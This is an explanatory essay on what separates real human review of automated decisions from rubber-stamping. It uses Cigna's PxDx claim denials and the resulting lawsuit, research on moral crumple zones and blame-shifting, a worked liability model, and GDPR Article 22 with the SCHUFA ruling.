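# Meaningful and Procedural Human Review of Automated Decisions

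## What makes a human review a decision rather than a formality?

Human review of automated decisions means having a person check what a computer system has decided, or proposes to decide, about somebody, such as whether to interview them, lend to them, pay their benefit or cover their medical bill. Some laws require it, and many companies promise it in their own policies. Software makes mistakes, some of them obvious to anyone who looks at the case, and a reviewer can correct them. But organisations use the word "review" both for spending an hour with the file and for clicking on a list of names, and the two can look the same to an outsider because both end in a signature.

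### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, built a system called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) in the early 2010s. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica described how it worked in a joint investigation with The Capitol Forum. Cigna's staff drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which the company would accept each one. Software compared each claim with the list. If the procedure did not match the diagnosis, the software denied the claim and sent the denial to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

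According to former employees, the medical directors then signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Internal documents put the total at more than 300,000 denials over two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That makes 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours: about two and a half working weeks of a single doctor's time, for every PxDx denial that the whole company issued in the period. (Not all claims go through PxDx, and ProPublica could not establish how many of those that do end in payment, so the 300,000 tells us nothing about the share of claims that Cigna refuses.)

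Cigna had a financial reason to keep its doctors from reading the files. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which passes through a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the company had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 its staff considered adding a nerve test to the list. They estimated that Cigna would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year it had been paying and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 a claim, less than the cost of an ordinary denial, so on these figures the change would save money only if nobody carried out the review.

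One of the people denied was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no previously documented deficiency, even though the test had been ordered to check for one. He then took the case to an independent reviewer, who read the medical record and, seven months after the test, found it justified. Cigna eventually paid. ProPublica described no other reversals and gave no success rate for appeals, but it did find a company document in which Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that rate held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 would have stood without anyone opening a file.

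Cigna disputes much of this account. It called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was incorrect to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. The trade outlet Becker's quoted company spokespeople at more length in *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. They said that PxDx pays providers automatically when the diagnosis codes are right, frees medical directors for more complex reviews, and runs only after the patient has had the care. They also said that a denial costs patients nothing extra if they stay within Cigna's network. Some of this is a fair defence of automatic *approval*, which needs no doctor, but it is a weaker defence of the denials. In its formal answer in court, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" at all, but admitted using it to determine whether certain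 services were medically necessary. The admission seems more important than the dispute over the word, since a simple list can decide a claim as finally as complex software can.

### What the court has decided so far

Cigna members brought a proposed class action in federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on the defendants' motion to dismiss in March 2025 (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). By then the case had six plaintiffs and three claims.

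Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because none had identified health plan terms that entitled them to payment. He let three of them proceed with the claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, to administer a plan faithfully and by its terms. Two of those three could also proceed under California's unfair competition law; the third had filed that claim too late. The other three plaintiffs lost on both the fiduciary duty and unfair competition claims because a Cigna medical officer declared that the company had not put their insurance claims through PxDx, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Drozd gave all six leave to amend.

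In the surviving claims, the plaintiffs alleged that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna replied that it had kept this promise because medical directors used PxDx. Drozd held that the ordinary meaning of the plan's words does not allow software to make the decision while a medical director only "pushes the button." A California statute also reserves such denials for licensed professionals competent in the clinical issues, and Drozd added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot even oversee the software. He rejected Cigna's argument that federal benefits law displaces the statute, partly because the statute changes what an insurer may sell. Californians cannot give up the licensed reviewer in exchange for a lower premium.

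Drozd made no finding that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds or did not open the files, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true. On 12 August 2026 the parties filed the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which left two named plaintiffs, only one of whom still has a claim under California law. Twelve days later, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They asked the court to let the plaintiffs file their request for class certification by 29 October 2026, with the last briefs on it due in March 2027. Until the court rules on class certification, nobody knows whether the case concerns two people or a very large number. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

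### The basic terms

An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or largely determines through a score, ranking or recommendation. The definition includes largely determined decisions to cover cases like PxDx, where a doctor signed every denial but, if ProPublica is right, the software determined the outcome. The *output* is what the system gives the reviewer, such as a score, a flag, a ranking or, with PxDx, a denial awaiting a signature. The *reviewer* is the person the organisation asks to confirm, change or reject that output or a decision based on it. An *override* is a reviewer's decision that differs from the output, which at Cigna would have meant paying a claim that PxDx had turned down.

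*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Experimenters have measured it in reviewers who had the evidence in front of them. It explains little about PxDx as the former employees described it, because the doctors never saw the evidence and so could not be swayed from it. The fault lay in how the company had arranged the work, and a less biased doctor would have signed the same denials.

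### Three places for a review

A person can review an automated decision before it takes effect, as Cigna's policies allegedly promised. Only this kind of review can spare the affected person the harm altogether. It also takes more work, because the reviewer has to check every output to find the few that are wrong.

Review can also happen after a decision, when the affected person appeals. This costs far less than reviewing every decision because most people never appeal, but that also means many wrong decisions may never be reviewed. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica that it made financial sense for an insurer to deny every claim and see which ones came back on appeal. Van Terheyden eventually got a real review, but he was a doctor who knew the refusal was wrong and pursued it for months over $350.

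A person can also supervise the system as a whole, with the power to change its rules or switch it off after looking at how it performs across many cases. At Cigna, the staff who decided whether to add the nerve test worked at this level, as did the lawyers who, according to a former official, approved the scheme. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared. ProPublica described no matching count of wrong denials, which is the number a supervisor would need.

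Supervising a system well does not make up for failing to review individual cases. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, discusses police officers who search air passengers whom a computer has flagged as possible criminals, based on booking records and social media data. Some of the officers can adjust the software according to what the searches turn up, which may spare later travellers but does not help the passenger being searched now. Nor does reviewing individual cases replace supervision, since a careful reviewer may correct the same error fifty times without anyone learning that the system keeps producing it.

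### Time, information and authority

*Meaningful review* is review by someone who has the time, information and authority to change the outcome on the merits of the case, and who uses them. *Procedural review* records a person's approval without the conditions needed to change the outcome on the merits. A review fails if the reviewer lacks enough time, information or authority, even if they have plenty of the other two.

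Even if Cigna had shown its doctors van Terheyden's whole file and told them to pay whatever they thought necessary, they could not have read the laboratory result at 1.2 seconds a case. Wagner describes a similar lack of time in self-driving cars. The driver can see the road and has full power to steer, but in the studies Wagner cites, drivers took around 10 seconds to regain basic control from the automatic system and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, and an emergency may not last that long.

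A reviewer with enough time and authority also needs the *primary evidence*, the underlying records and statements about a case, as distinct from the system's score or summary of them. A doctor whose screen shows only a procedure and a diagnosis that failed to match could spend an hour on the claim, with full power to pay it, and still know only that the two do not match. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims routed for denial lacked even such basic details as the patient's race and gender. A doctor could not have told from such a screen why another physician had ordered the test.

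*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) gives an everyday example of a person who lacks authority. A driver goes to register a car and brings proof of insurance on a phone, but the agency's rules require paper. The clerk can see that the insurance exists, has time to discuss it, and may well agree that the rule is silly. But the clerk has no power to make an exception, however well the driver explains the case.

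Formal authority may not be enough either. The police officers in Wagner's border example are free in theory to ignore the computer's suggestion. He thinks it highly unlikely that they do so, partly because the force uses each search to check whether its predictions are right, and needs the misses as well as the hits. (His support for this is conversations with people who know the field, so it is better read as a plausible account than as a measurement.)

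The three conditions all serve one test, which is whether the review could have changed this outcome for a reason drawn from the case, and whether it would have. The conditions establish that it could have, but whether it would have depends on how the reviewer uses them. If the file had held a good reason against the output, the test is whether this reviewer, working as they normally do, would have found it and acted on it.

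The phrase "for a reason drawn from the case" is also necessary. If a manager ordered reviewers to reverse one denial in twenty, picked at random, outcomes would change and the override figures would look good, but nobody would have reviewed the cases.

A reviewer can pass this test and agree with the system every time, provided that the system was right every time and a contrary fact would have changed the reviewer's answer. A reviewer can also pass it and get the answer wrong. The Cigna doctor who rejected van Terheyden's first appeal gave a reason that came from his records. The reason was poor and nearly circular, but the rejection appears to have been a bad decision rather than a formality. Bad decisions call for different remedies, such as better criteria or a second opinion, than missing ones do. The batch signature fails the test because a contrary fact could not have changed the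 outcome.

A signed form looks the same whether or not the reviewer would have noticed a mistake. Finding out whether they would have requires many cases, or a case where somebody already knows that the output is wrong.

### Where the distinction comes from

Two academic works from 2019 describe this distinction in terms that are still useful. A person with a role inside an automated process is usually called a "human in the loop", and most writers had treated whether there is one as a yes-or-no question. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, who work in law and information science, also asked whether a person *appears* to be in the loop, which gives four combinations.

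| | A person is in the loop | No person is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| No person appears to be in the loop | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that once had a function and is now only decorative, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. In *skeuomorphic humanity*, the decorative feature may be a chatbot with a human manner or a real employee who cannot affect the result. PxDx, as the former employees describe it, is an example. Van Terheyden's refusal letter was signed by a doctor, and he at first took it for a clinical judgement by somebody who did not know him. *Faux automation* is the opposite case, for instance a delivery robot that seems to drive itself while a worker in another country steers it.

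They accept that a person may sometimes be the right one to deliver a decision made by a machine, such as a grave diagnosis. But they object that people who wrongly believe a human is deciding will also believe they can persuade that human, and so lose a real chance to contest the decision. Voters, too, can hardly debate whether to automate a kind of decision if people still appear to make it.

Their definition of the loop leaves out the people who design and train the system, because the authors are concerned with influence on particular cases. Supervising the system as a whole therefore does not put a human in the loop. The definition does include someone who only moves a case up or down the queue, which would not be enough under the test above unless the move could change how the case ends. The authors also concede that the answers to both of their questions are matters of degree, which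 the four boxes do not show.

Wagner uses the term *quasi-automation* for systems that are completely automated except for humans who rubber-stamp the decisions. He worries that special rules for fully automated decisions stop applying as soon as a person is involved, so a company can avoid them by hiring someone to approve whatever the system decides. Besides the cars and the border searches, he examines content moderation at Facebook, where poorly paid contractors had a few seconds to judge each item that software or users had flagged.

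From these cases, Wagner drew seven criteria for telling quasi-automation from meaningful human review. Three correspond to the conditions above: how much time the person has, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether they have the authority to change the decision and regularly do so. Two more are the person's qualifications and the support they receive, since moderators, for example, look at disturbing images all day. The sixth is how far the person has to adapt to the system, rather than the designers fitting the system to the person. The last is legal liability. Wagner suggests that the more of it an organisation assigns to the operator, the more likely it is that the operator is there to take the blame.

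Wagner's criteria work well as a checklist, but they have gaps that matter in practice. He gives no thresholds, so we can use the criteria to rank two workplaces but not to judge whether either is good enough. Qualification and support are probably best understood as factors that determine how much time and information a reviewer needs, since a specialist may see in two minutes what a trainee misses in twenty. His requirement that the reviewer disagree "on a regular basis" also needs some care, because a perfect reviewer will almost never disagree with a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases. Rare overrides are a reason to look more closely, but we can't conclude from them that the review is a formality until we know how often the system errs.

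### An invented welfare office

That last number is usually missing in real cases, so a hypothetical example is useful. A welfare office has a system that compares benefit payments with wage records and flags 12,000 payments a month for suspension. Of these flags, 10% are wrong, so 1,200 people a month could lose money they are entitled to. The office has six reviewers, each with 120 hours a month for review. If they look at every flag, each reviewer handles 2,000 cases a month and has 3.6 minutes for each.

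This is about 180 times the average review time reported for PxDx, which was 1.2 seconds a case. At the PxDx rate, the six reviewers would clear the month's 12,000 flags in a combined four hours. Whether the longer time is enough depends on what they have to read.

In one of the 1,200 cases, the system has flagged a woman because her wages last month were above the limit. Most of the money was back pay for work she did before she claimed, which does not count under this office's rules, and her payslip shows this. A reviewer who opens the payslip and can cancel the flag will keep her payment running. If the payslip takes six minutes to find, or the screen shows only "earnings above limit", or the reviewer can add a comment but only a manager can cancel the flag, the office suspends her payment and records that a person approved it.

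The office might instead save the 720 hours and wait for complaints. If wrongly flagged people appealed at the 5% rate that Cigna expected of its patients, 60 of the 1,200 would get a review. The true rate could well be higher, since losing a month's income gives people more reason to appeal than a bill for a blood test, but those who appealed would still be without that income while they waited. Supervising the whole system might do the most good over a year. Someone who studied a few hundred wrong flags together could notice that back pay keeps causing them and have the rule fixed, but the woman would still need someone to read her payslip this month.

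## Who is held responsible once a person has signed?

Suppose the woman with the back pay goes two months without her benefit and then proves that the suspension was wrong. If the software had suspended her on its own, she could have blamed only the welfare office, which uses the system to make decisions about people (the *deployer*), or the company that built and supplied it (the *developer*). But the record shows that a reviewer approved the suspension, so the office and the company can now both blame the reviewer. *Liability transfer* is the movement of blame or legal responsibility from an organisation or its system to the person who approved the output. Blame and legal responsibility can move separately, since an employer can discipline a reviewer whom no court would order to pay.

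### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest an automated system when it fails to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. That person takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and ran it.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two maintenance workers who were trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened, both as designed, but the valve jammed and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not replace the water because workers had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control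 room showed this. The operators also had no direct gauge for the cooling water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water. They switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny this. But managers had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging and had chosen to keep the reactor running, and the information in the control room misled the operators. The presidential commission on the accident described such systemic problems at length, yet still wrote that the incident would have been minor without the human failures. The operators were in much the same position as a welfare reviewer whose screen shows only "earnings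 above limit".

Elish also describes a case in which blame did not fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that no dose had been delivered. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it, and that the technician had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. This suggests that people blame the nearest person when that person seems to have had a chance to step in, and a signature gives that impression whether or not the chance was real.

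Elish examines public perception of responsibility, mainly in America, and does not address legal liability. She chose accidents that illustrate her idea, so they show that moral crumple zones exist but not how common they are.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

Governments often rely on human review to make an automated system acceptable. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents that require or recommend such review: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He searched recent legislation, academic work, news stories and vendors' documentation, then sorted the documents by their main principle. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion,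 and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He did not draw a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for policies in general.

Green concluded that these policies assume people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, which most of the evidence contradicts. Rules against solely automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), have the rubber-stamp loophole that worried Wagner. Officials with real discretion tend to use it in the wrong cases. None of the policies that call for meaningful involvement sets a standard for judging whether a review has it. Green's claim that people are "unable" to perform this oversight is strong, since he also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. His evidence is a good reason to make agencies prove that a review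 works, but it does not show that no review can work.

He also concluded that oversight policies make flawed systems look safe to adopt, and shift accountability from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. His example is the Detroit police, who arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, said that facial recognition had not failed, and noted that the detective and a commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not decided to give detectives this tool.

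Green would replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by police, however accurate the software. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. People alone should decide where the need for discretion is high and the algorithm is poor, while the agency can rely mostly on a good algorithm where the decision needs little discretion. In mixed cases, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. If the plan depends on reviewers, the agency would have to test whether they can do what it expects of them, first with laypeople and then with staff like its own, and keep monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would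 then have to approve the plan. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

Under this scheme, the welfare office would have to find out before launch how many of the 1,200 wrong flags six reviewers catch at 3.6 minutes a case. If they caught 300, the person who launched the system anyway would have to explain the other 900. That seems clearly better than asking one reviewer why they missed one payslip. But advance approval does not settle who compensates the woman when a mistake gets through, and Green designed his scheme for government agencies, so it would not cover an insurer like Cigna.

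### How observers divide the blame

Elish's idea implies that adding a human supervisor should draw blame towards that person and away from everyone else. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, tested something close to this with 3,315 US residents. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a person that caused harm in medicine or war and was described as either "supervised by a human" or "completely autonomous". Participants held the supervisor of a supervised machine more responsible than the supervisor of an autonomous one. When the machine was supervised, they held it and all the other parties, such as its manufacturer, less responsible. The effect on ratings of the machine was small, with autonomy accounting for about 1% of the variation.

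Courts cannot make a machine pay, so someone else has to bear its share of the blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as the deletion of a business's data. The participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both of their cases, 69 had initially given the AI system some fault in at least one case.

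If a deployer answers for its system, it should absorb all of the system's share of the blame. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, it did not do so once the AI was removed, and the user, the victim or both ended up with more fault than before. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because removing one party and scaling the rest back up to 100% raises everyone's share. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found extra blame on the user or victim in 26 of 95 judgements. One juror first gave 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI and 10% to the victim. Without the AI, the deployer's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%.

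*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) offers indirect evidence about how people might blame reviewers. In one experiment, an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack bank accounts, or the roles were reversed. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. A reviewer's approval is often the last act before a payment stops, but approving involves much less choice than deciding to hack bank accounts. A reviewer also checks an AI's output for an employer, which is a different job from giving the AI instructions. Reviewers might attract less blame because the employer assigned the task, or more because catching errors was their job.

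Other experiments have found people willing to blame machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about identical driving mistakes and blamed machine drivers more than human ones. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people divide responsibility between a driver and a car's warning system if the system runs on AI, but not if it is purely mechanical. So the nearest human does not take all the blame. But blaming a machine does not make anyone pay, and the results of Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the deployer may not be the one who pays when somebody has to.

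### What a signature is worth to the deployer

A simple calculation shows how liability transfer could affect the length of a review. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any real office. The deployer chooses the number of minutes per case, *t*, that gives it the lowest expected cost:

0.6*t* + (1 − *s*) · 1000 · 0.1 · exp(−*t*/10)

The first term is the cost of the reviewer's time, at $0.60 a minute or $36 an hour. The second is the expected cost of mistakes. In it, $1,000 is what a wrongful suspension costs the office if it has to pay in full, and 0.1 is the share of flags that are wrong. The exponential is the chance that a reviewer still misses the error after *t* minutes, which is 37% after ten minutes and 14% after twenty. The share of liability that a signature removes is *s*, so the office pays in full for the errors a reviewer misses when *s* = 0 and pays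 nothing for them when *s* = 1.

An extra minute of review is worth paying for as long as it reduces the office's expected liability by more than $0.60. That minute saves 10(1 − *s*)exp(−*t*/10) dollars, which equals $0.60 when *t* = 10 ln((1 − *s*)/0.06). The table applies this formula to the office's 12,000 flags a month.

| Share of liability removed (*s*) | Best review time | Reviewers needed | Wrong suspensions that get through, out of 1,200 |
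|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 minutes | 47 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 minutes | 36 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 5 minutes | 9 | 720 |
| 0.94 or more | 0 minutes | 0 | 1,200 |

If a signature removes 90% of the office's liability instead of none, the office's expected cost falls from about $23 a case to about $9. The expected harm from missed errors rises from $6 a case to $60, of which the office pays $6 and somebody else bears $54. At 94%, the office does best if reviewers sign without reading. The six reviewers' 3.6 minutes would be the best choice for an office that expected a signature to remove about 91% of its liability, though a real office might have six reviewers because it cannot afford more.

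The model assumes that all cases are equally hard and that reviewers never cancel a correct suspension. It leaves out bad publicity, the cost of appeals, and the option of improving the system so that fewer flags are wrong. A public office might also care about the people it pays, which would lengthen the review at every value of *s*.

Nobody has measured *s* either. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence, so an office cannot escape a claim merely by naming one of its clerks. A signature seems more likely to save the office money by persuading a court or regulator that a careful person considered the case and that nobody was negligent. Whether that works depends on how closely the court or regulator examines the review. In the formula, *s* stays the same however few minutes the reviewer spends, which amounts to assuming that the court or regulator doesn't examine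 the review at all.

### The case for a named person

There is also a serious argument for holding the reviewer responsible. A reviewer who expects to explain a decision has a reason to open the payslip, and the woman has someone to show it to. If no particular person is answerable, she may spend months going back and forth between the office and the software company. Elish herself accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society as a person can.

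Some experimental evidence supports the claim about care. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave volunteers a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Volunteers who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. This was a laboratory task very different from deciding welfare payments, but the result also shows that the effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. Cigna's monthly scorecard made its doctors accountable for the number of cases they cleared, which gave them little reason to read the files.

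Accountability can also push a reviewer towards accepting the system's output. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants saw the radiologist as more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality. According to AZmed, a vendor of radiology software, 72.9% judged the radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed when the AI had flagged it, and 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For a lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

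A reviewer who is wrong along with the system is therefore blamed less than one who is wrong alone. This makes agreeing the safer choice for anyone worried about blame, even when they read the evidence differently. Office rules can add to the pressure. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override, a measure he says still needs evaluation. If agreeing takes only a click, such a rule makes reviewers answerable only for their overrides.

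Observers can become more lenient when they know more about the system and the review. According to AZmed, telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false alarms cut the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed brain bleed from 72.9% to 48.8%. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* was a follow-up with 282 participants. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both cases. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the abnormality.

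These judgements were based on short written cases, and real juries hear far more. They also show only how observers treat a radiologist, so we don't know whether the radiologist takes more care as a result. Still, the follow-up suggests that people give credit for visibly trying to form an independent view. A deployer could exploit this by staging a second reading that takes two seconds, so credit should depend on what the reviewer was able to do.

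### Tying relief to real capacity

The most direct remedy is to count the reviewer's fault as the employer's. American law already does something like this for employees in general. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two and treated the employer as 64% at fault, which was enough under state law to make it liable for the victim's full damages. If the same rule applied to a welfare office, blaming a reviewer would not reduce the office's liability. Nguyen and colleagues discuss treating an AI system's share of the fault similarly.

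Adding shares together works less well when the reviewer is a contractor or an outside professional, because employers are not generally liable for them in the same way. *Joint and several liability* covers more of these cases. It lets an injured person collect the full damages owed from any one of the parties at fault, who must then recover the others' shares from them. Nguyen and colleagues propose it for careless deployers and users of generative AI. (A 2026 Colorado law instead divides liability between developers and deployers in proportion to their fault.) Joint and several liability would protect a claimant when the reviewer cannot pay, but not when a jury shifts blame onto the claimant. In 23 of the 97 judgements, blame shifted to the claimant but not to the user.

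Both rules still require proof that someone was at fault, and the deployer holds most of the records. European law has done a little to address this problem. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the revised directive includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers defective products, so it would not settle whether an office's review was real.

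Bauer asks whether contracts could keep humans able to take over from an automated system. A client who buys a service with human backup cannot tell from good results whether the humans could still take over, so the provider has to pledge to pay if they cannot. If the client could prove only half of all failures, the provider would have to pledge twice the loss to compensate the client fully on average. English courts will enforce a payment above the actual loss only if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the client. In Bauer's model, courts recognise an interest in keeping human capability only if a market for that capability exists, and the market exists only if courts enforce the larger pledges.

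The model therefore has two stable outcomes. In one, courts enforce only compensation and no provider can credibly sell human oversight. In the other, courts enforce more than compensation and some providers can. In Bauer's figures for England, the market moves towards the compensation-only outcome once people expect courts to enforce less than 1.77 times the loss. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could cause this, and restoring the insurance would not reverse it. The reasoning is careful, but Bauer calibrated the figures from legal sources and his own earlier work rather than estimating them from data. He knows of no court that has recognised the interest in question. He also runs a compliance firm. His model covers pledges between businesses, and a benefit claimant has no such contract to enforce.

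A legislature could instead let a signature reduce liability only if the deployer proves that the review could have changed the outcome. Suppose the office in the calculation above got 90% relief for reviews of at least 28 minutes and none for shorter ones. It would choose 28 minutes, because that would cost about $17 a case and any shorter review would cost at least $23. When every signature earned the same relief, it chose five minutes. Reviewers could easily satisfy a rule about minutes alone by leaving files open on a screen, so the office should also have to show that they saw the payslips, could cancel a flag themselves, and caught errors when somebody checked. If it could produce only the signature, it would owe the woman the full amount.

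## What do European and British law require of the reviewer?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by machines, and regulators apply it even where a person has signed the decision without really considering the case. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the restriction to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from basing their assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended it beyond the courts, and the GDPR, which took effect in 2018, retained it.

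### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similar effects are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without human intervention. The text gives people a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but European regulators read it as a prohibition, so it protects people even if they don't know about it.

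An organisation can decide by machine alone only when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter rules apply to health data and other sensitive information.

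The welfare office has no contract with the people it pays, and their consent would mean little if they could lose the benefit by refusing. So the office would need a law authorising it to suspend payments by machine alone. If a reviewer takes the decision, it needs no such law, because the decision no longer rests "solely" on automated processing and Article 22 does not apply. The GDPR's duty to explain the system's logic, which is attached to automated decisions, can also cease to apply.

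The exemption makes sense because Article 22 exists to ensure that somebody weighs the case and can answer for the result, and a person who really decides does both. But if a signature alone were enough to qualify, the exemption would be the loophole that worried Wagner and Green. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities that is now the European Data Protection Board, addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must oversee it and consider all the relevant data. A decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the system's profiles without influencing the result, but not if the employee weighs other factors alongside the system's recommendation before deciding.

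The guidelines cover two of the three conditions for meaningful review, information and authority, but do not separately mention time. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, added time, along with training and independence, in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. On independence, the AEPD notes that an employer that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, or may limit how many decisions they can dispute. On time, it imagines a reviewer who has to check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which works out at 21 pages a minute. Nobody could do that, but the example is too extreme to help with ordinary workloads. At 3.6 minutes a case, a welfare reviewer with a ten-page file would need to read about three pages a minute, and the AEPD gives no criteria for deciding whether that is too fast.

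### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that sells scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

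The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 prohibits it unless an exception applies. The word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability about someone, and SCHUFA did the calculation by machine. For the effect on the person, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

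The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. (In a later case, C-203/22, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. According to Rijo, a company that pleads trade secrecy has to put the claim to a regulator or court and cannot simply refuse to answer.)

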